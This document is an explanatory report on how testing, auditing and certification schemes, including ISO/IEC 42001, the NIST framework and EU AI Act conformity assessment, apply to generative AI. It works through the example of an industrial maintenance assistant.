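# Third-party testing, audit and certification of generative AI: do they meet industrial safety requirements?

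## What testing, audit and certification are, and what industry needs from them

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, service or organisation meets written requirements. Testing, audit and certification are its best-known forms, and buyers of cars, food and electrical goods have relied on them for decades.

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, is new to testing, audit and certification. According to the UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies in 2024, and the quality of what they sell is unclear. Assurance means checking whether an AI system deserves trust and telling others the result. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. Providers are still launching new services. Singal (2026),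 in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that BSI, the British standards body, had opened schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management.

Suppose a manufacturer gives its maintenance technicians a software assistant. When a technician types in a question about a fault, the software looks up the relevant passages in the equipment manuals, and a language model bought from another company writes an answer from them. What would have to happen before a customer, a regulator or an insurer could reasonably accept that the assistant is safe enough?

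### From a requirement to a certificate

Somebody first has to write a requirement in a law, a standard or a contract. It can be as general as its author likes. For the assistant, it might be that answers must not leave out safety steps that the manual prescribes.

Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it doesn't specify which steps count, how many questions the assistant should face, who marks the answers, or how many misses are too many. A usable criterion might specify 500 questions about procedures that begin with cutting the power, a qualified technician to mark the answers, and a pass if at least 498 of them include the step. Much of the decision-making happens when a requirement is turned into a criterion, and a lenient criterion can undermine a strict requirement. The metric itself can also be bad. The UK Government cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as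 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, similarly warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, distinguishes several kinds of checking that people confuse in everyday speech. Testing determines a characteristic of a product by following a set procedure, such as asking the assistant the 500 questions. An audit gathers information and assesses it objectively against requirements that the parties fixed beforehand. An auditor might read the manufacturer's records, interview its engineers and review its test results without asking the assistant any questions.

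ISO/IEC classifies checks by who does them. A check by the maker is first-party, a check by someone with a user's interest is second-party, and a check by a body independent of the maker and with no user's interest is third-party. An external check is therefore not always a third-party one. A consultant who audits a manufacturer on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, and a firm that audits a supplier for a purchaser is doing second-party work. Regulators who enforce consumer protection law are also second-party, because they represent users. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), third-party testing makes most sense where non-compliance carries high risks, the market demands it or regulation requires it.

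If the evidence satisfies the reviewer, someone issues a statement that what was reviewed meets the requirements. This statement is called a declaration when the maker issues it and certification when a third party does. There is no standard term for a buyer's own approval. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, does not issue certificates, and its *Conformity assessment* explains that a company has to go to an outside certification body. A certificate has a scope, and anything outside that scope remains unassessed. It also gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. The body that issued it can repeat its checks at intervals, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the requirements are no longer met.

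Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. The accreditor does not retest the certified product. In the UK, the accreditor is UKAS, the national accreditation service. Since 1 January 2026, a single international organisation has managed mutual recognition between national accreditation bodies, as described in UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

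Accreditation is still limited for AI. In September 2025 the UK Government found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. UKAS was then piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. In August 2026, Tarre (2026) reported in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST now accredits companies that test the security of systems built on generative AI, because buyers had lacked a recognised way to judge such testers. Buyers still learn fairly little from the word "accredited" alone, since ISO/IEC allows an accreditor's authority to come from government, contracts or simply market acceptance.

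### Four things an assessor can look at

A certificate for "AI" could refer to any of four objects. The first is an organisation's processes, which an assessor examines to see whether the manufacturer keeps a register of risks, trains its staff and investigates incidents. The second is a foundation model, the general language model on which the supplier's many customers build. The third is an application, meaning the complete assistant with its model, instructions, manuals and filters. The fourth is a machine or plant that contains the application, along with the people working there.

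A good result for one object is only weak evidence about the others. A well-run company can deploy a poor assistant. A model that does well on general tests can still write a fluent answer from the manual for the wrong pump. An assistant that quotes the right manual accurately can still get someone hurt if the site has rewired the pump without updating the manual.

People who test AI for governments make similar distinctions. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), uses "evaluation" for work on the model and "testing" for work on the whole system, and asks for both. The US Defense Department's digital and AI office (CDAO) went further in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), with separate frameworks for the model, the model inside a system, how well the system helps its human users, and representative missions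 in a realistic environment. Process and result also need to be graded separately, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rubric for doing so.

### Who controls what in the maintenance assistant

*FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar assistant, an open-source platform that answers questions from the manuals of a mobile factory robot and of the software that directs a fleet of them, about 600 pages together. The researchers tested three openly available models on 30 maintenance questions that each needed both manuals. One, for example, required finding the physical port for a set of side-mounted lasers and the software parameter that handles their data. Every model scored above 0.88 out of 1 for groundedness, a measure of how far an answer rests on the passages that the platform retrieved. The researchers wrote no reference answers, so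 the scores do not show whether a technician who followed the advice would have fixed the robot.

In a commercial version, at least four parties have a hand in each answer.

| Party | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The language model, its updates and its built-in refusals | The manuals, the machines and the consequences of an answer |
| Integrator | The search through the manuals, the instructions to the model, the filters, the screen | How the supplier trained the model; what technicians do with the answers |
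| Manufacturer | Which manuals go in, who may use the assistant and for what, the contracts | The inner workings of the model |
| Site operator | The machines as they stand today, the technicians' training and supervision | Changes that the other three make, unless someone passes them on |

The integrator may be a department of the manufacturer, and the site operator may be the manufacturer's plant management or a separate company. The model supplier is a provider, meaning an organisation that develops AI or sells it under its own name. The manufacturer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses AI in its own work, but it also becomes a provider if it ships the assistant to customers under its own brand.

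This split makes the system harder to assess. The UK Government lists what assessors may need to see: the limits of the system's intended use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, how the system is monitored and changed, and the documents describing its management. No single company holds all of this for the maintenance assistant. An outside assessor's access could range from paperwork alone to the model's internals, depending on what each company agrees to share.

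### Five industrial requirements

Five demands on any assessment follow from the example. It must take place in the actual setting of use, make responsibility clear along the supply chain, fit the sector's existing rules, stay valid after the supplier changes the model, and measure failure rates where people can be hurt. This list is the report's own. No standards body has issued these five as a set, and a longer or shorter list could be defended. Each demand has support, most fully in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, which doesn't include every manufacturer, but the engineering problems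 are much the same.

Testing in the actual setting matters because a model's general ability transfers badly to a particular plant. Pulse and colleagues give two examples. A maintenance chatbot at Bosch drew on 49 documents from five production stations, and the standard retrieval method had low precision on maintenance questions. At a large aerospace manufacturer, jargon, abbreviations and inconsistent formatting in maintenance logs sharply reduced language models' performance unless someone had carefully prepared the data. CISA recommends moving in stages, from a dedicated test installation to realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached, and only then into production.

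Suppose the assistant omits the instruction to cut the power. The model may have left it out, the integrator's search may have missed the page, the manufacturer may have loaded an old edition of the manual, or the site may have altered the machine. Unless an assessment names who is responsible for each of these, the four companies can blame one another after an accident. CISA wants operators to define roles with the AI maker, the equipment supplier and the integrator, partly to avoid confusion over liability. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. An assessor can use the matrix in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which sets out each party's responsibility at each stage of the system's life and includes interview questions to check whether the party met it.

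Plants also have their own safety rules, some of them much older than generative AI. In the EU, the law requires some products to pass checks by a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. If an AI certificate ignores such rules, the manufacturer has to work out alone how the two relate. CISA says that current international AI standards broadly suit office IT, and that AI systems may fall short of the rigorous safety standards that industrial settings require. It advises that a plant's existing safety and incident procedures cover the new ways in which an AI system can fail.

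An update from the model supplier can change the assistant's answers even if the manufacturer has changed nothing. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says models are updated weekly, so annual certificates "quickly go stale". Weekly is a rough figure, and a customer whose contract fixes the model version has more time. A buyer needs to know which events trigger a new check, because surveillance on a fixed schedule will miss an update that arrives the day after the auditor leaves. CISA notes that changes to a production process can also affect a model's performance.

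Failure rates are the hardest of the five to supply. CISA says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments. The maintenance assistant only advises, but a wrong answer may mislead the person who decides, a risk that *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) raises for this kind of system. Operators should therefore know how often the system misses a real problem and how often it raises a false alarm, and should compare false alarms with how common real problems are. Suppose one question in a hundred concerns a procedure that can kill, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Over 10,000 questions, it raises 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so technicians will learn to dismiss its warnings.

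A small test cannot show that a failure rate is low. If an assistant answers *n* questions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty answers without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in ten. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, and the result holds only if the questions are a fair sample of what technicians ask. The Australian Government's *Statement 26*, part of its guidance on AI testing, asks testers to document how much real-world testing they did, why they chose those cases and whether the results are statistically significant.

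### What makes a testing platform standardised

A testing platform is standardised when different assessors using it run the same tests, score them the same way and report results in the same format. Two laboratories that assess the same assistant should then reach about the same result, and a buyer should be able to compare reports on competing assistants.

The ITU compares buying AI with visiting a car dealership, where customers can look up independently measured figures for performance, safety and convenience. AI buyers mostly cannot do this today. Someone buying a customer-service chatbot finds few such figures, and those that exist usually describe the model instead of the whole product. Procurement departments therefore weigh "little more than marketing prose" and struggle even to write a quality target into a request for quotation. Test results are also hard to compare across borders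 or sectors, according to the ITU, because standards bodies use vocabularies that only partly overlap and laboratories run safety tests under protocols that are rarely compatible. In maintenance research, Pulse and colleagues found that most studies rely on ad hoc question sets and manual inspection.

Their own platform shows that sharing software isn't enough to make scores comparable. Anyone can run it with the same metrics, but each factory loads its own manuals and writes its own questions, so a plant that scores 0.8 may simply have set harder questions than one that scores 0.9. Automated scoring can also be inaccurate. Pulse and colleagues cite a telecoms study in which scoring by text similarity proved unreliable for specialised vocabulary, which is also common in factories. Factories that share a flawed scorer will get wrong scores, even if those scores are easy to compare.

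Comparability also conflicts with the demand for assessment in the actual setting of use, because the more uniform the questions are, the less they reflect conditions at any one plant. A possible compromise is for sites to share scoring rules and a report format, while each draws its questions from its own manuals by a common procedure. The manufacturer could then fairly compare two competing assistants on the same manuals, but the results would be weak evidence of how either would perform in another company's factory.

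## NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001: assessing how an organisation manages AI

Because test scores from different plants are hard to compare, some schemes instead assess the company that runs the assistant. The two dominant documents for this approach are a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST framework is free and any company can follow it, but nobody issues certificates for it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, and outside bodies certify companies against it.

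### The NIST framework

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It is voluntary and, in NIST's words, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Its four core functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

Govern applies to the whole organisation and covers policies, roles and accountability. The other three apply to particular systems. For the maintenance assistant, mapping would mean writing down who uses it, on which machines, and who could get hurt by a wrong answer. Measuring would mean testing it for those risks and tracking the results. Managing would mean deciding which risks to reduce first and having a way to switch it off.

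The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial summary. Most subcategories describe a desirable outcome in a sentence or two. One example is that the organisation has demonstrated the system's performance in conditions similar to those where people will use it. This is close to the industrial demand for testing in the actual setting. But NIST doesn't specify how many questions to ask or what score is good enough, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

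That is the main reason nobody can get a certificate for following the framework. It contains something like requirements, but no criteria that would lead two assessors to the same verdict. NIST wrote it as guidance and runs no certification scheme for it. A supplier can still advertise that it is "aligned" with the framework, and a consultant can write a report agreeing, but a buyer would have to ask what criteria the consultant used.

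In July 2024 NIST added a profile that adapts the framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks. Several, such as obscene content, matter little in a factory, but others closely match the maintenance assistant's problems. These include "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods, such as an invented torque value; "human-AI configuration", which includes people trusting a system too much; and risks that come in through suppliers' components. The profile suggests actions against each risk but again sets no pass marks.

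NIST is now revising the main framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This should make little difference to a manufacturer concerned about incorrect torque values, though NIST may also make other changes.

### A profile for critical infrastructure

Industrial users have more to gain from a profile that NIST has only begun to write. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plans for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to address needs that general AI guidance tends to skip: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (losing functions gradually instead of all at once) and fail-safe operation. It is also meant to help operators turn their needs into requirements that suppliers can act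 on.

One of their examples, "deterministic diagnostic assistants", is close to the maintenance assistant. They describe these assistants as giving traceable reasons for their recommendations, using a bill of materials that lists the AI components. An investigator could use this list to find out which model version and which edition of the manual the assistant used for a bad answer.

Determinism is harder. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a technician who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. An integrator can remove much of that randomness, but a deterministic assistant can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same error every time. Testers are more likely to catch an error that repeats, but the answer is no safer for the first technician who acts on it. Fail-safe operation might help more. For instance, the assistant could show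 the manual page without writing an answer whenever its search finds no clear match.

The concept note is two pages long and contains no requirements yet. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. (NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* explains that an executive order of 29 September directed the agency to adopt the term "super intelligence", which it now uses instead of "AI".) Operators and suppliers can join the group that advises on the profile, according to NIST's *Concept Note* page. Until a draft appears, a manufacturer can use the note as a list of questions for suppliers, but not as evidence of safety.

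### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and its sister body IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Anyone who has worked with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, will recognise the layout. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- **Clause 4, context.** The organisation decides which activities its management system covers and works out what customers, regulators and others expect of it.
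- **Clause 5, leadership.** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Clause 6, planning.** The organisation sets objectives, assesses its AI risks and chooses how to treat them. It also assesses the possible effects of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society.
- **Clause 7, support.** It provides money, competent staff and controlled documents.
- **Clause 8, operation.** It carries out its plans, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes.
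- **Clause 9, performance evaluation.** It monitors results, audits itself and reports to management.
- **Clause 10, improvement.** It corrects failures and deals with their causes.

Annex A adds 38 short controls (specific measures for reducing risk) under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and to set the criteria, so the organisation chooses both the test and the pass mark.

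An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in ISO/IEC 42001. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has decided it needs and gives reasons for including or leaving out those in Annex A. A manufacturer that buys its language model might leave out some controls on developing AI, but it would have more trouble explaining why it had left out those on suppliers. Two companies can hold the same certificate but have quite different statements, so a customer should ask to see both documents.

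### From stage one to surveillance

The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. In stage one, auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage two. They check the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and look for evidence that the company has audited itself. A company with serious gaps can fix them before stage two begins.

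In stage two, the auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They interview staff, watch work and sample records. If a procedure requires a test after every model update, they might pick two updates and ask for the results. A major failure to meet a requirement blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. For a minor failure, the company needs a correction plan that the auditors accept. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

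A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller recertification audit before it expires. Each surveillance audit covers only part of the system.

Auditdata (2026), a Danish software company, has published one such certificate. The on-site audit ended on 2 April 2026, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. The scope covers the use of AI in software development and operation, in consulting and in internal processes, under version 2 of the company's statement of applicability. The certificate expressly doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so Auditdata may advertise its certified management system but may not put the certificate's mark on a product.

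Cloud providers also use these certificates. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one covering four named services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to language models. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. A manufacturer that built its assistant on Bedrock could cite the certificate as evidence of how AWS manages the service. But the certificate doesn't cover the assistant's manuals, its search or its instructions to the model, and the model itself may come from another company.

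### Who checks the certifiers

An auditor who knows quality management may not know how language models fail. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the standard sets competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the certification market is new.

The standard's table of contents (ISO, 2025) outlines its rules for certifiers. They must manage conflicts of interest, and their auditors must demonstrate both general and specific technical knowledge. A compulsory annex governs how long an audit takes, which limits certifiers' ability to compete by offering very quick audits. Other rules cover remote audits, surveillance, and suspending a certificate or reducing its scope. The chapter on process covers the steps from the first application to the handling of complaints, but none is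 devoted to testing the client's AI systems.

Accreditors can use ISO/IEC 42006 to approve certifiers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). UKAS was still piloting this approval in September 2025, but by November BSI held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart. Approved certifiers are still few in some places. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported in September 2026 that the accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certification bodies worldwide.

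### How many certificates, and at what price

ISO/IEC 42001 has far fewer certificates than the older standards. The ISO Survey counts valid certificates from accredited certifiers each year. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) gives 1,611,729 certificates for ISO 9001 at the end of 2025, and 599,532 for ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, at the end of 2024.

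The 2025 survey was the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, and its count is the more reliable one. NovelVista, a training company, gives a rougher figure of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, citing industry compilations. Even if the true number is several times higher, most buyers will rarely meet a certified supplier.

Reliable prices are even harder to find. An auditor with 13 years' experience writes in CertBetter's *Industry News* that this is the most immature certification market they have seen, with consultants still working out what to charge. Because ISO/IEC 42006 regulates audit time, a manufacturer can at least ask competing certifiers how many auditor-days they have calculated and why. Besides the certifier's fee, the company has to pay for writing procedures, keeping records and training staff, though a firm that already runs ISO 9001 will have much of this in place.

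The manufacturer may also decide against formal certification. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* notes that companies using AI only internally are less likely to seek it. The commercial reason for certification is stronger once the manufacturer sells the assistant to other firms.

### Auditing the manufacturer

Suppose the manufacturer does apply. An auditor would probably ask for most of the following.

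| Evidence | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Scope and AI policy | Whether the assistant and the plants that use it fall within the certified system |
| Risk and impact assessments | Whether they consider injuries from wrong answers, and who accepted the remaining risk |
| Statement of applicability | Reasons for including or leaving out each control |
| Test plan, pass mark and results | Whether the manufacturer set the pass mark before release and kept the results |
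| Register of manuals | Which editions are loaded, and who approves a new one |
| Contracts with the model supplier and integrator | Who must announce a change, and who investigates a bad answer |
| Training records and instructions | Whether technicians know when to check the manual themselves |
| Logs, fault reports and corrections | Whether reported errors lead to a cause and a fix |
| Internal audits and management reviews | Whether managers saw the problems and acted |

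This is useful evidence, and a company that cannot produce it probably shouldn't give technicians the assistant. But even if a manufacturer has all of this evidence, its assistant could still give a dangerous answer.

Suppose the manufacturer sets a pass mark of 98% on a test of 500 questions, and the assistant gets 492 right. The safety manager records the result, accepts the remaining risk in writing and tells technicians to check every torque value against the manual. Three months later, a technician asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on a pump cover. The manual gives 60 newton-metres, but the search finds the page for a larger pump, and the assistant answers 90. The technician is in a hurry and skips the check, and a bolt shears. The manufacturer logs the incident, traces the cause and corrects the search.

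The manufacturer did not breach ISO/IEC 42001. It assessed the risk, met its own criterion, trained its staff and dealt with the failure, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. The error was foreseeable, since eight wrong answers in 500 is a rate of 1.6%, or about 160 in every 10,000 similar questions. The auditor could have found that rate in the manufacturer's own files.

There would be a breach only if something else had gone wrong, such as a missing pass mark or earlier reports of bad torque values that nobody followed up. A good auditor might also object that 98% makes no sense if the manufacturer's own risk assessment treats injuries as unacceptable. The finding would then be that the manufacturer's documents contradict each other, and the auditor would still have no outside limit to hold the assistant to.

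### Procedure and performance

The case for certifying management is still a serious one. The same standard can cover a hospital, a bank and a pump factory, so a buyer with many suppliers has one thing to ask for. It makes a company name the people responsible, including at the boundary with its suppliers, where the maintenance assistant is weakest. It also copes with change better than a one-off test does. Last year's test score describes last year's model, while a rule that staff must retest after each update still applies to the new one. (The rule only helps if the manufacturer hears about the update, which depends on its contract with the model supplier.)

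Oracle, which has an interest here because it has pursued certification itself, goes further and argues that a management system is essential precisely because nobody can always guarantee a generative system's outputs in advance. Oracle is right that outputs can't always be guaranteed, but it is still possible to measure how often they are wrong, and their unpredictability is as much a reason to do that as to have good procedures.

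Critics can object that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's procedures rather than the performance of its AI. Two manufacturers could hold identical certificates even if one's assistant makes ten times as many errors as the other's. Defenders can reply that performance figures don't mean much without procedures. A score of 492 out of 500 can't be relied on if nobody recorded which model version took the test, if the manuals have changed since, or if the team wrote the questions after seeing the answers. Somebody also has to read the result and be able to stop a release.

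That reply seems right to me, but it doesn't make the certificate proof of safety. It shows that a buyer needs sound procedures to trust a test result, and the buyer still needs the result itself. A customer of the manufacturer would do well to ask for the certificate's scope, the statement of applicability, and the latest test results with the pass mark and the reasons for it. AIUC-1, a newer private scheme for AI agents, tries to cover both procedures and results by adding technical tests to the audit.

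KPMG (2025) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't replace laws or regulations either. European standards bodies have drawn up a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the EU's AI Act.

Evidence from older standards is mixed on whether management certificates reduce harm. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors grew faster in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard, and ISO 9001 is about quality, so any effect on injuries is at best a side effect. There seems to be no comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001. Its oldest certificates are less than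 three years old, and a few hundred companies would be a small sample for studying rare accidents.

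## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment before sale

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is law. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems to complete a conformity assessment before they sell a system or put it to use. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems below the high-risk class can be sold without one.

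The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. There are therefore no assessment results to study yet, and the legal text is the best evidence of what a pass will prove.

### How a system becomes high-risk

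An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* summarises as eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. For employment, the European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of software that sorts CVs.

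A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system by arguing that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their performance, behaviour or other personal traits.

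For products, two conditions must hold. The AI must be either a product that a listed EU product law covers, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one. That law must also require a third party to assess the product.

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component to cover any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The definition excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or quality control. But calling a system an assistant doesn't exclude it if its failure would endanger people or property.

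Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name, object to the condition about third-party assessment. Most of the product laws predate the AI Act, and legislators did not have AI in mind when they decided which products need an outside check. Makers of custom-made medical devices, for instance, rarely need one. Custom-made software that informs life-or-death diagnoses can therefore stay outside the AI Act's high-risk class, even though it falls in the highest risk class under the medical rules. The Omnibus did not close this gap.

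### Where the maintenance assistant falls

In its basic form, the maintenance assistant is probably not high-risk. Looking up procedures for factory pumps is not an Annex III use, and an app on a technician's tablet isn't normally a component of the pump, even though a wrong torque value can endanger someone. If the manufacturer built the assistant into the pump, the main rules would come from the EU's Machinery Regulation, because the Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime.

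A change of use or setting could alter the answer.

| Use of the assistant | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians look up procedures in an ordinary factory | Not high-risk | No Annex III use, and not part of a regulated product |
| Supervisors rate technicians by the questions they ask | High-risk | Management of workers (Annex III) |
| The training department marks apprentices' tests with it | High-risk | Vocational training (Annex III) |
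| A waterworks relies on it to warn of dangerous pressure | High-risk | Safety component in critical infrastructure (Annex III) |
| A lift maker builds it into lifts to tell technicians whether the shaft is safe to enter | High-risk | Safety component of a product that needs a third-party check |

Supervisors' use of the logs to assess technicians is the change a manufacturer is most likely to overlook. The assistant may already record who asked what, and a supervisor may decide to monitor a technician who asks too many basic questions. The exemption for low-risk systems would not apply, because rating people in this way is profiling.

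The assistant comes under the Act's full requirements because it produces a performance rating, not because it gives torque values, even though a wrong torque value can break a bolt and injure someone. A safety engineer may find this odd. The Act protects fundamental rights as well as physical safety, and it leaves much of physical safety to product and workplace law.

These classifications are interpretations of the Act, and a court could disagree. The Commission has published draft guidelines with worked examples, and the law firm William Fry says the Commission resisted pressure for a broad reading in them. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

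### What providers and deployers have to do

A software company that sells the version for waterworks would be its provider and would have to comply with Articles 9 to 17.

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The company must identify foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Article 10 sets quality rules for training and test data.

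The company also has to document how the system works (Article 11), make it log events automatically (Article 12) and give buyers instructions that state its accuracy and limits (Article 13). People must be able to oversee the system and overrule it (Article 14). It must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose (Article 15). Article 16 lists the company's formal duties, including the conformity assessment. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for everything from design to reporting serious incidents.

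The Act does not specify how many pressure warnings a system may miss. The provider chooses the metric and the threshold, as under ISO/IEC 42001, but the Act limits that choice more. The threshold must suit the system's intended purpose, and a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, can challenge a provider whose threshold is too lenient.

The waterworks, as deployer, has fewer duties, which are set out in Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

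Article 26 does not require the waterworks to test the assistant on its own pumps. The provider's tests must reflect the intended use, but one provider may sell to hundreds of sites with different equipment. A site that wants the assistant tested in its actual setting has to arrange the tests itself or require them in the contract.

Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. The duty doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems, so the waterworks would not need to fill in the template.

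### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under the Act, a company can be a provider without selling anything, because the definition includes a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A manufacturer that hires an integrator to build its maintenance assistant may therefore be the provider from the first day of use. Provider status has few consequences as long as the assistant is not classed as high-risk.

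Under Article 25, a company also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a manufacturer that bought a ready-made assistant and began using it to rate technicians would make it a high-risk system. The manufacturer would then have to complete all the required documents, tests and procedures, even though somebody else wrote the software.

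When a manufacturer turns an AI assistant into a high-risk system, the Omnibus gives it a stronger right to help from the original provider. The provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Regulators can fine a provider that refuses. But the provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers have good reason to put that restriction in their terms, so a manufacturer should check for it before putting the assistant to a new use.

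The supplier of a language model used inside a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This addresses the industrial demand for clear responsibility more directly than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, though a small integrator may have little power to negotiate with a large model company.

### Most providers assess themselves

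Most stand-alone high-risk systems do not need an outside examiner. Article 43 prescribes internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics, and describes it as a procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (quoted by Jacobs and colleagues). Hiring software, exam scoring, credit scoring and the waterworks' assistant all follow this procedure.

DATUREX's *Annex VI* reproduces the whole procedure, which is only a few sentences long. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, including those on risk, data, oversight and accuracy. It also verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale are consistent with that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies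 the CE marking.

In conformity assessment, this is a first-party declaration, not a certificate. A CE marking on the waterworks' assistant would show that the provider has declared compliance and accepted legal responsibility for it, but no one outside the company need have tested the assistant. A careless declaration is still risky, since fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. However, a regulator might examine the provider's file only after an accident.

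Jacobs and colleagues also criticise internal control for checking the quality management system only once, with no later surveillance. They argue that examining an AI system once is inconclusive if it keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to explain, because much then depends on how the provider handles surprises. The argument applies to language models, whose behaviour is hard to explain.

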